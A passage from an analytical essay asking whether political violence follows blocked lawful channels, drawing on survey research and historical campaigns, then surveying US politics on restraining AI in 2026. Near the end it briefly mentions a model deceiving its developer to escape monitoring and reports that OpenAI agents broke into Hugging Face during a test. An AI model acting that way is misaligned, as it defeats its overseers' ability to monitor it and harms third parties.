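| Trust in institutions | −0.17 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Approval of political violence | | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | No estimate | 0.35 |

Political efficacy, meaning influence or representation in politics, is the closest the review comes to measuring whether people see political channels as closed. Across seven samples totalling 14,305 people, its average relationship with approval of violence was tiny, with a plausible range of −0.13 to 0.04. That range is consistent with a modest protective effect on average, but not a large one.

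Trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts was a better predictor of approval of violence. People with more trust were less likely to approve, though the correlation of −0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in approval. The correlation was −0.12 in European samples and −0.44 in the two samples from elsewhere. *Does context matter?*, a follow-up analysis of the same research, also found a weaker link with trust in Europe.

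Perceived injustice was only weakly correlated with approval of violence (0.08) but more strongly with willingness to take part in it (0.28, or about 8 percent of the variation). The table's figure for behavior covers only injustice against the person, whereas the figures for approval and willingness also include injustice against a group. Someone who thinks politics is rigged would probably report little influence, little trust and a good deal of injustice. These results suggest that feeling without influence matters least of the three, which fits the earlier suggestion that capture is more dangerous than an honest defeat.

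The evidence is thinnest for actual violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues have no pooled estimate of how political efficacy or trust in institutions relates to violent behavior, so even this large body of research has not tested the central claim of the blocked-channel explanation among individuals. Previous imprisonment had the largest correlation with behavior (0.63). Losing a job (0.37) and having friends who break the law or hold radical views (0.30) also had larger correlations than personal injustice did. None of these three factors describes the political system, although a radical friend could persuade someone that the system is closed.

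People who were willing to engage in political violence also tended to be willing to take part in lawful activism (a correlation of 0.44) and to have taken part in it before (0.33). If people turned to violence only after giving up on lawful politics, those willing to use violence should be less willing to take part in lawful activism. The positive correlations suggest that strong commitment to a cause makes people more open to both. They don't rule out that a few committed activists lose hope and turn to violence, because so few cases could have little effect on a correlation across thousands of people.

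Most of the studies measured beliefs and approval of violence at the same time, so, like the surveys by Tausch and colleagues, they can't show whether the beliefs led to the approval. The results also varied widely between studies, so an average correlation may not describe any particular movement well.

### How far approval is from violence

Researchers disagree about where radical action begins. *When social movements fail or succeed* lists blocking a highway as a conventional action, but Tausch and colleagues put it outside accepted norms. *Navigating the boundary between 'normative' and 'non‐normative' collective action* (2026) notes that this second category also includes riots and political violence. An experiment could therefore find that failure makes people "more radical" when it has only made them more willing to block a road.

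Measures of support for violence can also mislead. In the Indian survey, all three statements that measured it included the words "even though I do not condone the violence itself." A student could therefore get the highest score for supporting violence while saying they didn't condone it.

Even people who approve of political violence rarely commit it. Wolfowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 1 percent of people with radical beliefs ever act on them violently. A 10 percent rise in the number of people who approve of violence would also not necessarily mean 10 percent more attacks, because those who come to approve of it after a lost campaign may be less committed than those who already did, and many may change their minds again once the disappointment fades.

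## Did groups that turned violent first run out of lawful options?

Historical campaigns provide some of the evidence about actual violence that surveys lack, because historians know roughly when a movement's lawful efforts failed and when its attacks began. Defenders of political violence often call it a last resort, which is partly a claim that a group attacks only after it has tried lawful methods and lost them. If that is true, violence should start after a lawful channel closes and ease when the channel reopens.

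The four cases below are the campaigns of the British suffragettes, the African National Congress, the Basque separatists of ETA and American opponents of abortion. All four campaigns turned violent, so they can't show how often closed political channels lead to violence. But each movement had many members who faced the same obstacles and stayed peaceful.

### The suffragettes and the lost bills

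By 1910 British women had been petitioning for the parliamentary vote for more than 40 years. They could not vote for the people who made the law, but they had many allies in the House of Commons. In 1910 and 1911 MPs backed two Conciliation Bills, which would have given some women the vote, by majorities of more than 100. The government never gave either bill enough time to pass, and in March 1912 the Commons rejected a third by 14 votes. One route remained, because the government had said that MPs could try to add women to its own bill, which extended the vote to more men.

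In January 1913 the Speaker of the Commons ruled those amendments out of order, and the government dropped the bill. The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), led by Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel, responded by stepping up a campaign of bombing and arson. According to *Suffragette bombing and arson campaign*, incidents averaged 21 a month in 1913. By August 1914 the damage had reached about £700,000 (roughly £85 million in 2023 money). The historian C. J. Bearman notes that this figure excludes works of art and minor acts of militancy.

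The Speaker's ruling made the violence worse but did not start it. WSPU members had been breaking windows since 1908 and had set fires before the ruling. But the WSPU suspended most of its militancy for much of 1910 and 1911, while the Conciliation Bills still had a chance, which is good evidence that its leaders were paying attention to the lawful route. The pause also suggests that exclusion alone did not drive the militancy, because women had never had the vote. How close they seemed to getting it did change between 1910 and 1913. This resembles Eisinger's finding that protest flourished in cities with both openings and barriers.

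Most organized suffragists faced the same defeats without turning to violence. The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, which kept to lawful methods, had more than 50,000 members by 1914. After the 1912 vote, it allied with the Labour Party and helped Labour candidates fight elections. The movement therefore still had lawful options in 1913, and its larger wing was using a new one.

The WSPU ended its campaign in August 1914 because war broke out. Parliament didn't give the vote to many women over 30 until 1918, so the reform can't explain why the attacks stopped. It is harder to say whether the attacks helped bring about the reform. Pankhurst insisted that nothing worth having had ever been won without such methods. Historic UK's *Suffragette Outrages* reports that the attacks won no sympathy from Parliament or the public. By 1918, MPs were also thinking about women's war work and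 the votes of returning soldiers.

Militancy may even have helped to block the lawful route to the vote. WSPU members smashed windows across central London a few weeks before MPs voted in March 1912, which gave waverers a reason, or at least an excuse, to vote no. The bill lost by 14 votes, so the window-smashing could have affected the result, although Irish nationalist MPs had their own reasons to oppose the bill.

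### The ban on the ANC

The African National Congress (ANC) fits the last-resort account better than the other three. From its founding in 1912 it tried petitions, delegations, strikes and, in 1952, a campaign of nonviolent lawbreaking in which police arrested more than 8,000 people. Black South Africans could not vote for the parliament that made the laws they were protesting. In March 1960 police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, and in April the government banned the ANC. Its leaders still helped call a national strike in May 1961, which the government met with troops and mass arrests. The ANC's new armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe, began a campaign of sabotage that December.

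Nelson Mandela described this sequence at his 1964 trial. "All lawful modes of expressing opposition to this principle had been closed by legislation," he said of white supremacy, according to the Nelson Mandela Foundation's *Prepared to die* (1964). In the text that World History Commons reproduces, he said that the movement first broke the law without violence, and turned to violence only after the government had outlawed this form of protest too and used force against its opponents.

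He gave another reason, which people quote less often. He thought that government policy had made violence by black South Africans inevitable, and that without responsible leaders it would turn into terrorism between the races. This was a reason to take charge of the violence, and it would have had some force even if a few lawful routes had stayed open.

Mandela denied that the sabotage was terrorism. (In the Foundation's text, he says there was no way to succeed without "sabotage"; in the other, the word is "violence.") A definition that includes attacks on property would cover it, since the saboteurs wanted to influence the government and white voters. Umkhonto carried out about 200 attacks in its first 18 months, mostly on property and with orders to avoid killing, but its bombs killed civilians in the 1980s.

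Public dates support Mandela's account that the massacre came first, then the ban, then the first sabotage. This corroboration matters because he was on trial for his life and had a strong motive to say that he had no choice. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the defendants decided to put their positions on record because the government planned to challenge them over politics.

Even so, few people took up arms. The ANC claimed as many as 100,000 members in the 1950s, while the armed wing had hundreds of early recruits. Albert Luthuli, the ANC's president, was still publicly committed to nonviolence, and he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize six days before the sabotage began.

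President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban in February 1990, and the ANC suspended its armed struggle that August. Of the four campaigns, this one stopped soonest after the channel opened. The legal change may not have been the only cause, since Soviet support had collapsed and secret talks had been held for several years. Political violence continued in South Africa, killing about 14,000 people between 1990 and the first democratic election in 1994, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and of its rival, Inkatha.

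### ETA after Franco

ETA's violence rose after Basque nationalists gained lawful political options. The group formed in 1959, under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, to win independence for the Basque Country. Franco banned opposition parties, and Basque nationalists could not campaign lawfully. Sánchez-Cuenca, in *La violencia terrorista en la transición española a la democracia*, counts 43 people killed by ETA between its first killing in 1968 and Franco's death in November 1975, or about six a year. Basque groups killed 355 people from 1975 to 1982, or more than 40 a year. ETA's main branch, ETA-m, killed 308 of them.

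Within those years, ETA-m's violence also increased as lawful options opened, the reverse of what the last-resort account predicts. Spain held free elections in June 1977, and parliament passed an amnesty that October for the last prisoners convicted of terrorist offenses. ETA-m began its big offensive at the end of that year. Its deadliest quarter was the last one of 1978, when it killed almost 40 people. Spaniards voted to approve a democratic constitution in the same quarter.

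Sánchez-Cuenca finds that state forces killed about seven people a quarter throughout the transition, with little change as terrorism surged and then fell, so police violence does not explain the surge.

His explanation begins with a split among Basque nationalists over the 1977 election. During 1976 ETA observed something like a tacit truce while the nationalists explored an alliance. In the spring of 1977 they met to decide whether to take part in the election. The moderate Basque Nationalist Party had already decided to run. ETA-pm, one branch of ETA, joined in through an electoral coalition after the government let some prisoners leave jail for exile. ETA-m, another branch, refused to take part without a total amnesty. Most people followed the moderates, and the crowds that had marched for amnesty stopped marching once they had won it. The radicals now had few supporters and used weapons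 to make up for it.

Sánchez-Cuenca sees a similar pattern in Italy. Left-wing terrorists there killed 27 people from 1971 to 1976 and 124 from 1977 to 1982, after the Communist Party moved toward supporting the government and broke with the groups to its left.

On this account, opening a channel can increase violence for a while by drawing away the moderates who had held the movement together. Those who remain outside do so partly by choice, since ETA-m could have run in the 1977 election. The last-resort account holds only in a weaker form. The 1978 constitution declares Spain indivisible, so Basques could campaign for independence but had almost no chance of getting it. Someone who cared only about independence could reasonably have called the lawful route closed. But ETA's allies still took part in legal politics through Herri Batasuna, a party founded in 1978 that the Uppsala Conflict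 Data Program describes as widely known to be ETA's political wing.

Basque nationalists with much the same goals had already split over violence under Franco, when all of them were shut out of lawful politics. Arovite's *Timeline of terrorism in the Basque Country (1968-2011)* records a 1972 meeting between ETA and members of the Basque Nationalist Party's youth organization. Some of the young nationalists joined the armed struggle, and others preferred to continue peacefully.

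The Basque Country voted for an autonomy statute in 1979 and elected its own parliament in 1980. ETA killed more people that year than in any other. Terrorism fell sharply in 1981, which Sánchez-Cuenca attributes mainly to a record number of arrests the year before. The leaders of one branch, ETA-pm, had meanwhile found that armed attacks hurt their electoral prospects, and the branch soon disappeared. Another branch, ETA-m, continued its armed campaign until 2011 and dissolved in 2018 (Buesa 2022, *ETA*).

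### Anti-abortion violence in the United States

American opponents of abortion could vote, lobby, sue and run for office throughout, and they did all of these well. But they had a real complaint about blocked channels, because from 1973 the Supreme Court barred every elected legislature from banning abortion early in pregnancy, however many voters wanted a ban. They could still try to amend the Constitution or elect presidents who would appoint different justices. In the late 1980s a group called Operation Rescue also blockaded clinics, and police made tens of thousands of arrests at the blockades.

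The anti-abortion movement then lost several times in two years. In June 1992 the Supreme Court upheld the core of the right to abortion, although Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. In November voters elected Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights. In May 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to blockade a clinic. In March 1993 a gunman in Florida killed a doctor, the first American abortion provider killed by an opponent of abortion. Two other men killed four people in 1994.

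In *The Strength of the Weak*, a chapter from his Gifford Lectures, Michael Ignatieff writes that a person who believes abortion is murder, and sees the electorate steadily refuse to ban it, may feel that violence is a justified last resort. The alternative, he writes, is to accept majority rule. But someone who loses a vote can also keep trying to change minds, as most of the anti-abortion movement did. The 1992 Supreme Court ruling that upheld the right to abortion also let states require waiting periods and parental consent. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. Congress banned one late abortion procedure in 2003, and the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Nobody could have predicted the later changes in 1993, but it was clear even then that there would be more elections and more vacancies on the Court.

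The timing of attacks on abortion providers and clinics gives the blocked-channel explanation some support. Seven men killed 11 people in such attacks from 1993 to 2015, and all seven attacked under Bill Clinton or Barack Obama, presidents who supported abortion rights. But clinic bombings had peaked in 1984 under Ronald Reagan, who sided with the anti-abortion movement. Seven attackers is also a very small sample, and the later ones could have drawn on the example of the earlier ones.

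The anti-abortion movement's gains did not end the violence either. No abortion opponent killed anyone at a clinic between the end of 1994 and January 1998, but the federal government had also started prosecuting blockades and protecting clinics. In 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, clinics reported more arsons and burglaries to the National Abortion Federation, their professional association, than in 2021.

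Tens of millions of Americans wanted abortion to be illegal in most or all cases and saw the same defeats as the killers did. The killers may have differed from them in their beliefs about killing rather than about politics. Paul Hill, who killed two people in July 1994, had publicly argued the year before that force was as legitimate in defense of an unborn child as in defense of any other child. Someone who accepts that argument would have the same reason to attack even if the lawful campaign were winning.

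### The order of events

The table compares when each campaign became violent with the closure that people usually blame for it.

| Campaign | First attacks | Closure | Worst period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffragettes (WSPU) | 1908 (broken windows) | January 1913 | 1913–14 |
| ANC | December 1961 | April 1960 | Late 1980s |
| ETA | 1968 (first killing) | Dictatorship, 1939–75 | 1978–80 |
| Anti-abortion attackers | 1970s (arson) | 1992–94 | 1984 (bombings), 1994 (killings) |

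The ANC and ETA both began attacking after the state had shut them out of lawful politics, but ETA did most of its killing after Spain allowed it to take part. The suffragettes and the anti-abortion attackers were already using violence when their bills and court cases failed, and their violence then became more frequent or more serious. A closed channel seems to explain the escalation of these campaigns better than their beginnings. The escalation also has other explanations, since groups that start by attacking property often move on to more serious attacks as they gain experience and lose their cautious members.

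### Is terrorism ever a last resort?

The political scientist Max Abrahms argues in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) that terrorist organizations "never use terrorism as a last resort" and seldom take the chance to become peaceful parties. He lists this as one of seven habits that don't fit what he calls the strategic model, in which groups weigh their political options and choose terrorism only after finding the others blocked.

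Abrahms relies partly on comparisons between countries, in which more terrorist groups operate where people have more freedom to speak and organize. Those comparisons are weak evidence, since freedom also makes groups easier to form and to report on. His better evidence comes from Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow, who studied Italy from 1966 to 1973. They found that political violence was part of the protests from the beginning, when lawful protest was widely available. Abrahms also lists left-wing groups in Western Europe and the United States that chose terrorism while peaceful parties and organizations pursued similar aims.

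Abrahms thinks people join terrorist groups mainly for close ties with the other members. This would explain why groups turn down generous compromises, fight rivals who share their goals and carry on after their grievance has gone. It would also mean that giving them a lawful outlet does little good.

Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) reply in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that the article is a welcome critique but overreaches. They argue that a strategic account can explain all seven habits if it looks inside the group, especially at how leaders relate to the people they claim to represent. For example, ETA's decision to kill more people after democracy arrived makes more sense as the strategy of a minority losing its followers to the moderates than as a way of opening a closed channel. In the conflicts with the Provisional IRA and Hamas, governments sometimes made concessions that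 satisfied the groups' supporters but not the groups, and the violence then fell. A lawful outlet can therefore matter even if the militants refuse to use it.

"Never" is also too strong. The ANC tried other methods for almost 50 years, although Abrahms could answer that its early sabotage was not terrorism by his definition, because it did not target civilians. And even if terrorists always have some alternative, such as writing letters to the government after their party is banned, it may have no chance of working.

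The answer depends largely on whether "last resort" means that a group had no lawful options left or that it believed it had none. Crenshaw (1985), in *Ideological and Psychological Factors in International Terrorism*, argues that terrorist organizations act on a subjective reading of the world rather than on objective reality. The Spanish Maoist group GRAPO, which killed 64 people during the transition, thought the new democracy was a farce that hid the old regime. If its members sincerely believed this, they may have felt they had no other options even though Spain had just held free elections. Abrahms's evidence shows that such groups usually did have other options, but it can't show what they believed, and a mistaken belief that they had none can still be a cause of terrorism.

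The political philosopher Michael Walzer doubts that anyone reaches the last resort. In *Excusing Terror* (2001), an essay for The American Prospect, he argues that a movement would first have to try everything, and more than once. It can't claim after one failed demonstration that murder is its only remaining option. He calls politics "an art of repetition," in which activists learn by doing the same things over and over. He also thinks that most terrorists favored terrorism from the start and call it a last resort only afterward.

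Taken literally, Walzer's standard is impossible to meet, because a group can always hold one more march. It therefore works better as a demand for evidence than as a finding. Someone who claims to have tried everything should be able to say what they tried, how often and what happened. Mandela could list many such attempts. Repeated attempts also take time, and someone who believes that people are dying every day may feel they can't wait, but haste doesn't make violence more likely to succeed.

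Like Crenshaw, Walzer distinguishes a group that is weak against the state from one that can't persuade the people it claims to speak for. He thinks the lack of popular support leads to terrorism, since a group with a mass following could use strikes and demonstrations. This is close to what Sánchez-Cuenca found in Spain. It fits South Africa less well, because the government there responded to strikes and demonstrations with shootings and bans.

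His most useful suggestion is to imagine the meeting at which a group debates whether to use terrorism. Some members argue against it, so the others can't truthfully say later that they had no alternative. The suffragettes had such a dispute in 1912, when Frederick and Emmeline Pethick-Lawrence, who had helped to lead and finance the WSPU, objected to its plans for more destructive attacks. According to an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Young Hot Bloods*, Christabel Pankhurst made it clear that she had "no further use" for them. They left and continued to campaign for the vote.

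### Causes, justifications and the killing of President Garfield

Attackers who say "we had no other way" may be explaining what led them to violence, justifying it, or both. They have an interest in saying it even if it played no part in their decision. The best evidence that a lack of options did contribute is how they act when their options change. The suffragettes held back from violence while a suffrage bill had a chance of passing, and the ANC stopped its violence when the government legalized it. But ETA could credibly say it had no lawful options under Franco, and it killed far more people once that claim had become much weaker.

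An attack may be unjustified even if it really is a last resort. Schwenkenbecher, a philosopher who defends one of the more permissive positions, would allow terrorism against innocent people only to avert a moral disaster such as genocide, and only as a proportionate and publicly declared last resort. Even this narrow exception depends on who decides that a disaster is under way, since a man who killed abortion doctors would have said that there was one.

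The People's Will (Narodnaya Volya), the Russian group that killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881, argued that violence was a last resort, for others as well as for itself. In a translated statement to the European public after the killing, the group said that Russian revolutionaries had long relied on peaceful persuasion and had done nothing that other states would have forbidden. The encyclopedia entry *People's Will* quotes a radical of the time who said that they could not act by persuasion without freedom of speech or of the press.

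That July, Charles Guiteau shot the American president, James Garfield, who died in September. The People's Will printed a black-bordered notice of his death and condemned the killing. *The Nihilists and President Garfield*, published in New Zealand's Temuka Leader in February 1882, gives an English version. The group's executive committee wrote that political murder in a country where people could speak freely and choose their laws and rulers was the same kind of despotism it was fighting in Russia. The committee held that violence was justifiable only against violence.

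This principle ruled out attacks that other revolutionaries might have cheered, and it fits the group's other limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007), the People's Will thought it right to kill an official only if he was deeply complicit in oppression and his death would help the struggle.

But the group gave up nothing by protesting, since it had no quarrel with Garfield and wanted the sympathy of people in the West. The protest also described the United States too favorably. American women could not vote in national elections, and many black southerners could not do so safely. Guiteau was a poor test of the principle because his main grievance was that the government had refused him a diplomatic post.

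In an open letter to the new tsar, Alexander III, the group promised to give up violence if he granted an amnesty and let the people freely elect an assembly. Accepting the offer would have been a much better test of whether a lack of lawful options caused the violence, but he refused, and the police broke up most of the organization within a few years. Had he accepted, some members might have kept the promise, while others might have decided, as GRAPO did in Spain a century later, that the new democracy was a farce.

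### How violence affects lawful campaigns

If violence is a last resort, it should offer at least some chance of success. In an earlier study of 28 terrorist campaigns, Abrahms found that none achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. He also cites polls showing that the British public became less willing to withdraw from Northern Ireland after the IRA attacked British civilians. A violent wing can therefore harm the prospects of people still pursuing the same cause lawfully.

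Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested part of this in six experiments, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Participants read about activists who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, defined as those most people see as harmful to others or highly disruptive. Those who read about extreme tactics thought them immoral, identified less with the activists and supported the movement less. An earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, found this for animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests.

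Extreme tactics put off even people who agreed with the cause. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic entrance. Liberals reacted the same way to protesters who caused a traffic jam to keep Trump supporters from a rally. Willer said the researchers were surprised that the effect was so consistent across groups.

These tactics are far milder than arson or murder, and the experiments measured reactions to a short text rather than to months of news coverage. Killing people would presumably lose a movement more support, but the experiments don't show how much more. They also leave out the main argument for extreme tactics, that such tactics attract attention and put pressure on institutions. The researchers accept that argument and call the conflict between publicity and popularity the activist's dilemma. A campaign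 that needs a majority at the next election should care most about popularity, but a campaign that needs a single frightened official to give way might not, at least in the short term.

The effect may also depend on how closed the political system is. Willer thinks protesters who fight a repressive dictatorship might keep their moral standing because the public sees them as striking back at something worse. He notes that several violent revolutions won broad support. If so, violence would lose a movement the most support where it has the most lawful options. This would help explain why the ANC kept much of its support at home and abroad through decades of armed struggle, while the killers of abortion doctors embarrassed their own side.

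Activists may not realize that extreme tactics can lose them public support. The researchers surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics. They tended to believe the tactics would win the public over. A movement that makes this mistake could lose support because of its own tactics and take the loss as further proof that lawful politics doesn't work.

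## How open is politics to people who want AI restrained?

By December 2026, Americans who wanted AI restrained could vote, lobby, sue and protest, and politicians had started to take up their demands. Supporters of restraint had won laws in three states and nearly every local vote on data centers, but no federal law and no treaty. How closed politics looks depends on what a person wants. California already requires AI companies to publish their safety plans, but people who want every company in the world to stop building more powerful systems have won almost nothing.

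### Congress

No federal law governs how companies build, test or release their most powerful AI models, although members of Congress have proposed bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, though the House did pass a bill that week on who pays for data centers' electricity. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

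Stronger proposals followed, including three that were under consideration in early December, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

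| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of development |
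| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not comparable | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development |

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress had passed it on the first day of 2027. But an emergency power to halt dangerous models would begin almost at once.

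Supporters of these proposals face something closer to deadlock than defeat. None of the proposals has lost a floor vote, but a law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, which makes each a veto player. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again.

The new Congress should be friendlier, since Democrats won both chambers in November. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper put their possible Senate total at 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

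Hickenlooper also wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly." He asked the candidates for Democratic leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the job, replied with a plan that includes such a ban (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer had more declared supporters, 16 to six, but 31 senators were undecided or had not made their views clear. Schumer's spokesperson also promised comprehensive AI legislation.

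Safety advocates have access to this process. When three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, one of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking comments from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Access has not always been so public. Hickok and Rotenberg recall that they and the youth group Encode Justice objected in 2023 when Schumer organized off-the-record meetings on AI for senators (*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't respond to what companies tell senators in such meetings because they can't hear it.

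### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has also repeatedly considered stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

The next serious attempt was milder. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Safety advocates disagreed about how bad a deal this was. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the override. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised the draft's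 focus on catastrophic risk but also opposed the override.

The draft had both stronger and weaker provisions than the state laws it would have replaced. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft could count harm that built up over several incidents as a catastrophe, while the state laws require a single incident. But its definition of a safety incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

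Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the override. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party for the bill they introduced in July. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. By December, Trahan's revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws, and neither did its two rivals. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision, so the concession to the states may have lost the bill Republican support.

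The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to overturn state AI laws in court. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. The order does not itself cancel any state law, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out. In April 2026 the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it.

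Colorado's law is about discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophes, so the suit did not directly threaten the rules that safety advocates care most about. A broad ruling against Colorado could still weaken those rules.

### State laws after SB 1047

The best-known defeat for safety advocates came in California. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The bill would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it hasn't overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

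Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Supporters of SB 1047 got part of what they wanted, but not its broad liability for harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over SB 1047 is part of the reason state bills more widely have shifted from liability toward transparency.

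New York and Illinois followed California, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

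State politics is open to people who want AI restrained and has been fairly responsive, given that these three laws passed within about a year of one another. None of them bans or pauses AI development. If a state tried to, companies might move the work elsewhere, though the state could still regulate what they sold to its residents.

### The White House's voluntary rules

The White House went from opposing most AI safety rules to negotiating its own. The administration spent its first year dismantling the Biden administration's safety efforts, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. If Bullock is right, the government responded more to a new danger than to years of lobbying by people who had predicted it.

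The resulting rules are voluntary. An executive order set up pre-release safety testing but ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On September 29 the White House presented an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

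OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

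The promises companies made to the president give advocates some of what they asked for, much sooner than a law would have. But advocates can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and a later president can drop the arrangement.

Outsiders also know little about how the government reviews AI models before release, and of all the American channels, this review comes closest to excluding them. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, officials decided not to publish the framework, so only the participating companies would know its details. Other people can still write to the White House or complain to the press, but they can't propose changes to rules they haven't read.

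### Local votes on data centers

People who oppose data centers have been much more successful. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). By June, 14 states were considering moratoriums on new data centers (Abrams, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, 2026).

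These votes are good evidence that ordinary people can beat very rich companies at the ballot box, but weaker evidence about the politics of AI safety, because opponents of data centers mostly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution. If one town rejects a data center, the company can build it somewhere else. Someone who fears human extinction gains little if the same model is trained 200 miles away, unless so many towns refuse that computing power becomes scarce.

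The exit polls have a similar limitation. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This figure combines two issues and doesn't show which policy those voters wanted.

Abrams writes that law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centers as a potential national security threat. This could make even local politics less open, because residents who worry about ending up in a police file may stay away from public council meetings.

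### Lawsuits

Advocates can also ask a court to restrain AI where Congress hasn't. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

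Four days later California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

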